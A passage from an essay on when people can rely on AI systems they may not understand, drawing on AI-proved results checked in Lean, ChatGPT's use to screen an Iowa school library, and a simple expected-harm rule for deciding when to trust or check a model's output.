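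When people underrate a person, they may waste her time or punish her unfairly. Maya's teacher makes her relearn the area of rectangles. A school that trusts a faulty detector can accuse an honest student of cheating, overrating the software and underrating the student at once. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) suggests that if institutions let models settle what disputed words mean, people who expect to be ignored may also stop offering their views. This is one way that misjudging knowledge can become an injustice, though the paper does not measure how often it happens.

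### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of these worries because computers can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. Mathematicians do this with proof assistants such as Lean, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules.

One example concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Imagine n switches that can each be on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The problem is to decide whether any setting meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method needs at least

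2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than 0

In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved this false. Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science. Leaving aside smaller factors, the new method takes about

2^(C × n log log n ÷ √log n) steps, for some constant C

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so no fixed c can work.

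Fortnow had not verified the proof himself when he wrote this, two days after the announcement, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Yuen likewise presumed that the proof of his own problem was correct, because there was said to be a Lean version, but he needed time to digest it.

People can check a proof without understanding it, too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," he writes. He says he understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He also gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted the people who had written and read them. So mathematicians relied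 on results they did not understand long before AI, though the people who proved those results presumably understood them.

It isn't obvious what a formal proof leaves out. In Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*, a mathematician says that some people regard an informal proof as valid only if it explains why a formal one exists, while others think informal proofs contain something more. Fortnow's adviser was asking for an idea of why the proof works, which might be part of what a formal proof leaves out.

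People who understand a result can also see what does *not* follow from it. Someone who knows only that the exponential time hypothesis is false might expect faster ways to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Fortnow explains that the new method gives none, because translating the route problem into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the gain disappears.

Someone also has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one in the paper. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own paper, the company relied on AI models to match its Lean proof to its published one. If the two theorems differ, readers could believe one that Lean hasn't checked, though the mismatch wouldn't make the checked theorem false. People can reduce this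 risk by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

Some things are obvious to people but hard to prove in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example in which a computer has to compare strings of bits and combine the results. Any expert can see that this takes a reasonable amount of time, so Fortnow did not mention it when he published the proof on paper, but proving it formally is very complicated. If mathematicians trusted only what Lean had checked, they might favour topics that are easy to formalise, and so risk Messeri and Crockett's illusion of exploratory breadth. But this difficulty may not last. Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major result of the kind he had thought would be hard to formalise.

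### Recovering the understanding

Within two days of the refutation of the hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof designed to be simple rather than to give the best bound. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to study OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

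Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) describe this kind of work in more detail in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. One of their problems, 3SUM, asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many researchers thought nobody could reduce the exponent. Claude found a method that did. The two authors then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, and the final version takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude also checked the paper's main results in Lean.

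For a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. So the result has little practical use by itself, and most of its value lies in what people can learn from it.

The problem comes down to multiplying two tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer matter. Computing those entries one by one is slow, and the usual fast method also computes the unwanted ones. The new algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, skipping operations that affect only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed, and they explain which features of this formula made it work. They also showed how to avoid random choices and extended the method to questions that arrive one at a time.

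They also point out a wider consequence. For years, researchers had proved statements of the form "if 3SUM is hard, so is this other problem". Each proof turns one problem into another, so a fast method for the second gives a fast method for the first. This network of proofs had seemed to show that many problems were hard, but it now gave faster methods for them. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) soon proved the main results in a second way.

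But understanding does not always come this quickly. *Even more on AI and math* discusses an AI's solution to its author's open problem. The author was glad to know the answer but unsatisfied with the proof, which was well written on the surface but gave little intuition. It continued through complications that would have made most mathematicians look for a simpler approach. The number of results also slows understanding. OpenAI released 712 papers on one day in October. When a student told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the exponential time hypothesis had been disproved, Aaronson (2026) wrote that experts were still struggling to digest the earlier results. Famous problems attract people who want to simplify the proofs, but many of the other results may wait a long time for someone to do this.

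Yuen, Aaronson and the blogger all said openly what they did not yet understand, so these mathematicians were not under an *illusion* of understanding. Mathematicians may avoid this illusion because they regularly have to explain proofs to one another, and so find out when they can't. Messeri and Crockett's warning may apply better to fields where a good prediction can be mistaken for an explanation.

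The results also weaken part of Hila's argument. The models proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they did more than pass on knowledge that people had already justified. Hila allows that models may find new patterns, but says that people must be able to explain them before they count as knowledge. On that view, a theorem that Lean has checked but nobody understands is not yet fully known, although mathematicians can safely use it. Mathematicians still had an incentive to understand reliable proofs, at least for the most famous results. But they choose their work partly because they enjoy understanding things, so they may be a poor guide to what an insurance office would do.

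### A school library in Iowa

Most fields have no automatic checker like Lean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023, the district used ChatGPT to screen its library instead of having staff review every book.

Staff could easily catch some mistakes, such as ChatGPT describing a scene that isn't in a novel, by reading the book. But suppose two characters close a bedroom door and the chapter ends. Reasonable people might disagree about whether the book depicts a sex act, and no program can prove one of them right in the way that Lean can check a proof without any of a mathematician's understanding. To check ChatGPT's answer, a librarian has to interpret both the law and the passage, which is the job the district wanted to avoid.

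Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that institutions constantly have to settle what vague words mean, but they worry about chatbots doing it. An institution usually has a procedure, with identifiable people who give reasons and can face an appeal, whereas a chatbot gives one confident answer that readers may treat as final. A chatbot can also easily be applied to a whole library. The paper reports that some judges have also used language models to help decide the ordinary meaning of words in law.

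The Iowa case shows that an institution relied on a model for a legal judgement, but not how many of the model's answers were wrong. Staff in a hurry would have made mistakes too. If the district had asked two librarians to judge a sample of the same books separately, it could at least have checked whether ChatGPT disagreed with them more often than they disagreed with each other.

### A rule for deciding when to rely

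A simple calculation can take both errors into account. Suppose that relying on a model gains B if it understands the task and loses H if it does not, compared with doing without it. If p is the probability that it understands, relying on it gains on average

pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If relying on a model that doesn't understand does nine times as much harm as relying on one that does understand does good, people should rely on the model only if they are more than 90% sure that it understands. If the harm is no greater than the benefit, being more than 50% sure is enough.

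The rule can also be written in terms of odds, as p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ B. With these numbers, the odds of understanding must be better than 9 to 1. The teacher who became 95% sure after hearing a clear explanation of inflation had odds of 19 to 1, which is enough.

Checking each output lowers the loss. Suppose a check catches a share c of the bad outputs before they do harm, never rejects a good one, and costs k each time. People should then rely on the model when

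p > ((1 − c)H + k) ÷ ((1 − c)H + B)

| Check on each output | Probability of understanding needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Catches half the bad outputs, free | 0.82 |
| Catches 90% of them, free | 0.47 |
| Catches 90% of them, costs 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Catches all of them, costs 0.2 | 0.20 |

Checking proofs with Lean is close to the case in the last row of the table, because a model's mistakes do little harm. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof that Lean has checked even if they think it very unlikely that the model understands mathematics. In the Iowa library, a quick check would catch invented scenes but not doubtful interpretations, so the district needed much better evidence that ChatGPT could do the job.

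For dangerous abilities, the more harmful mistake is usually to assume that the model lacks them. If unnecessary precautions do 1 unit of harm and an attack on an unprepared system does 9, precautions are worth taking whenever the probability of the ability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can find weaknesses in the bank's encryption. That is too low for the bank to rely on the model to test its security, but high enough that it should prepare for someone using the model to attack it. The bank could miss this if it asked only whether the model "really" has the ability.

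The numbers are hard to estimate, and the harm may fall on somebody other than the person deciding. If Hila is right, part of it falls on everyone. An engineer may be right, on any given day, to save an hour by not working out why a formula holds, but a firm whose engineers all do this every day may end up with nobody who can explain its bridges. People who apply the rule to one decision at a time will miss that harm, so the firm has to address it separately, perhaps by requiring some engineers to keep working out the formulas themselves.

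### When reliability matters more

A system can give right answers without understanding, and people who understand can still make mistakes. The rule above doesn't allow for either case, so it is often better to replace p with q, the probability that the output is right.

Suppose an accountant thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot understands the tax rules. She has checked its work on 1,000 ordinary returns, and 960 were right. If the harm from a wrong return (H) is 9 and the benefit of a right one (B) is 1, the chance that a return is right (q) must be above 0.9. The record suggests that q is about 0.96, so she can rely on the chatbot for similar returns without deciding whether it understands the rules. A colleague who understands tax well but gets only 85% of returns right because he rushes would not meet the same standard.

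Now suppose the government changes the rules. A chatbot that understands how they fit together might get 95% of the new cases right, while one that had been matching the wording of old cases might get 40%. Since the accountant can't tell which kind she has, her estimate becomes

q = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675

This is too low. Whether the chatbot understands matters a great deal now, because its record no longer covers the cases she has to deal with. She can find out more about its understanding, or she can check a new sample. For a single unusual case with no chance to check, she can only find out more about its understanding.

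### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This should make it harder for them to drop a correct answer without noticing, as some participants in the film experiments seem to have done.

The medical trials described by Lin offer some support, since doctors gained more from AI when they and the AI first assessed each case separately. But the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments, so the improvement may have come from the synthesis rather than from assessing the cases separately first.

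People can still defer to advice after committing to their own answer. In the population quiz run by Colombatto and colleagues, participants answered first and still switched more than half the time when the advice disagreed. They might have deferred even more if they had seen the advice first, but no group in the experiment did. A better test would randomly vary whether people answer before or after seeing the advice and keep everything else the same. It would also need to include plenty of correct AI answers, because if the AI were always wrong, people who stubbornly kept their own answers would appear to have good judgement.

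Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's also leaves a record of disagreements. Suppose a clinic finds that a doctor and an AI disagreed on 40 of 200 cases, and that the AI was right in 30 of those 40 (75%). The doctor now knows to take the AI's disagreement seriously. But if H were 9 and B were 1, the clinic would need 90%, so it should ask for another opinion the next time they disagree. If the doctor had seen the AI's answer first, many of those disagreements might never have been recorded.

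### Showing sources and the status of claims

A second proposal is for AI systems to show where each claim comes from and how well supported it is. When an AI system interprets a text, Razeghi wants it to show the supporting passages, identify its sources and assumptions, and offer rival readings. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, propose cues that mark uncertainty and reveal conflicts. They are particularly worried about "false confirmation", in which a user's hunch and a model's answer are both wrong, but the user takes their agreement as evidence that they are right.

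Both papers argue for a design without testing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the available signs of trouble inside a model vary between models and tasks, and that nobody has fully validated them. A label such as "recalled from a source" or "guess" could therefore be wrong, and readers might trust the answer more because of the label. The reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues provides better evidence for wording that matches a model's confidence.

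Labels are more useful when readers can check them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams state on the first page of their paper that Claude discovered the algorithm, that they reworked it and take full responsibility, and that Claude verified the main results in Lean. Readers learn something different about what to trust from each statement, and anyone who doubts the last one can run the Lean proof.

Sources help mainly by making claims quicker to check. If ChatGPT had given the Iowa district a page number for every scene it objected to, a librarian could have looked up each one in a minute or two and decided whether it counted. The page numbers would help only if she looked them up, and she might not, because a list of them can be reassuring by itself. Razeghi distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept bad advice from a machine, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act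 because the machine gave no warning. Checking page numbers would catch only errors of commission, because a book that ChatGPT wrongly passed would have no page numbers to look up. To find those books, the librarian would have to read a random sample of the ones it had not flagged.
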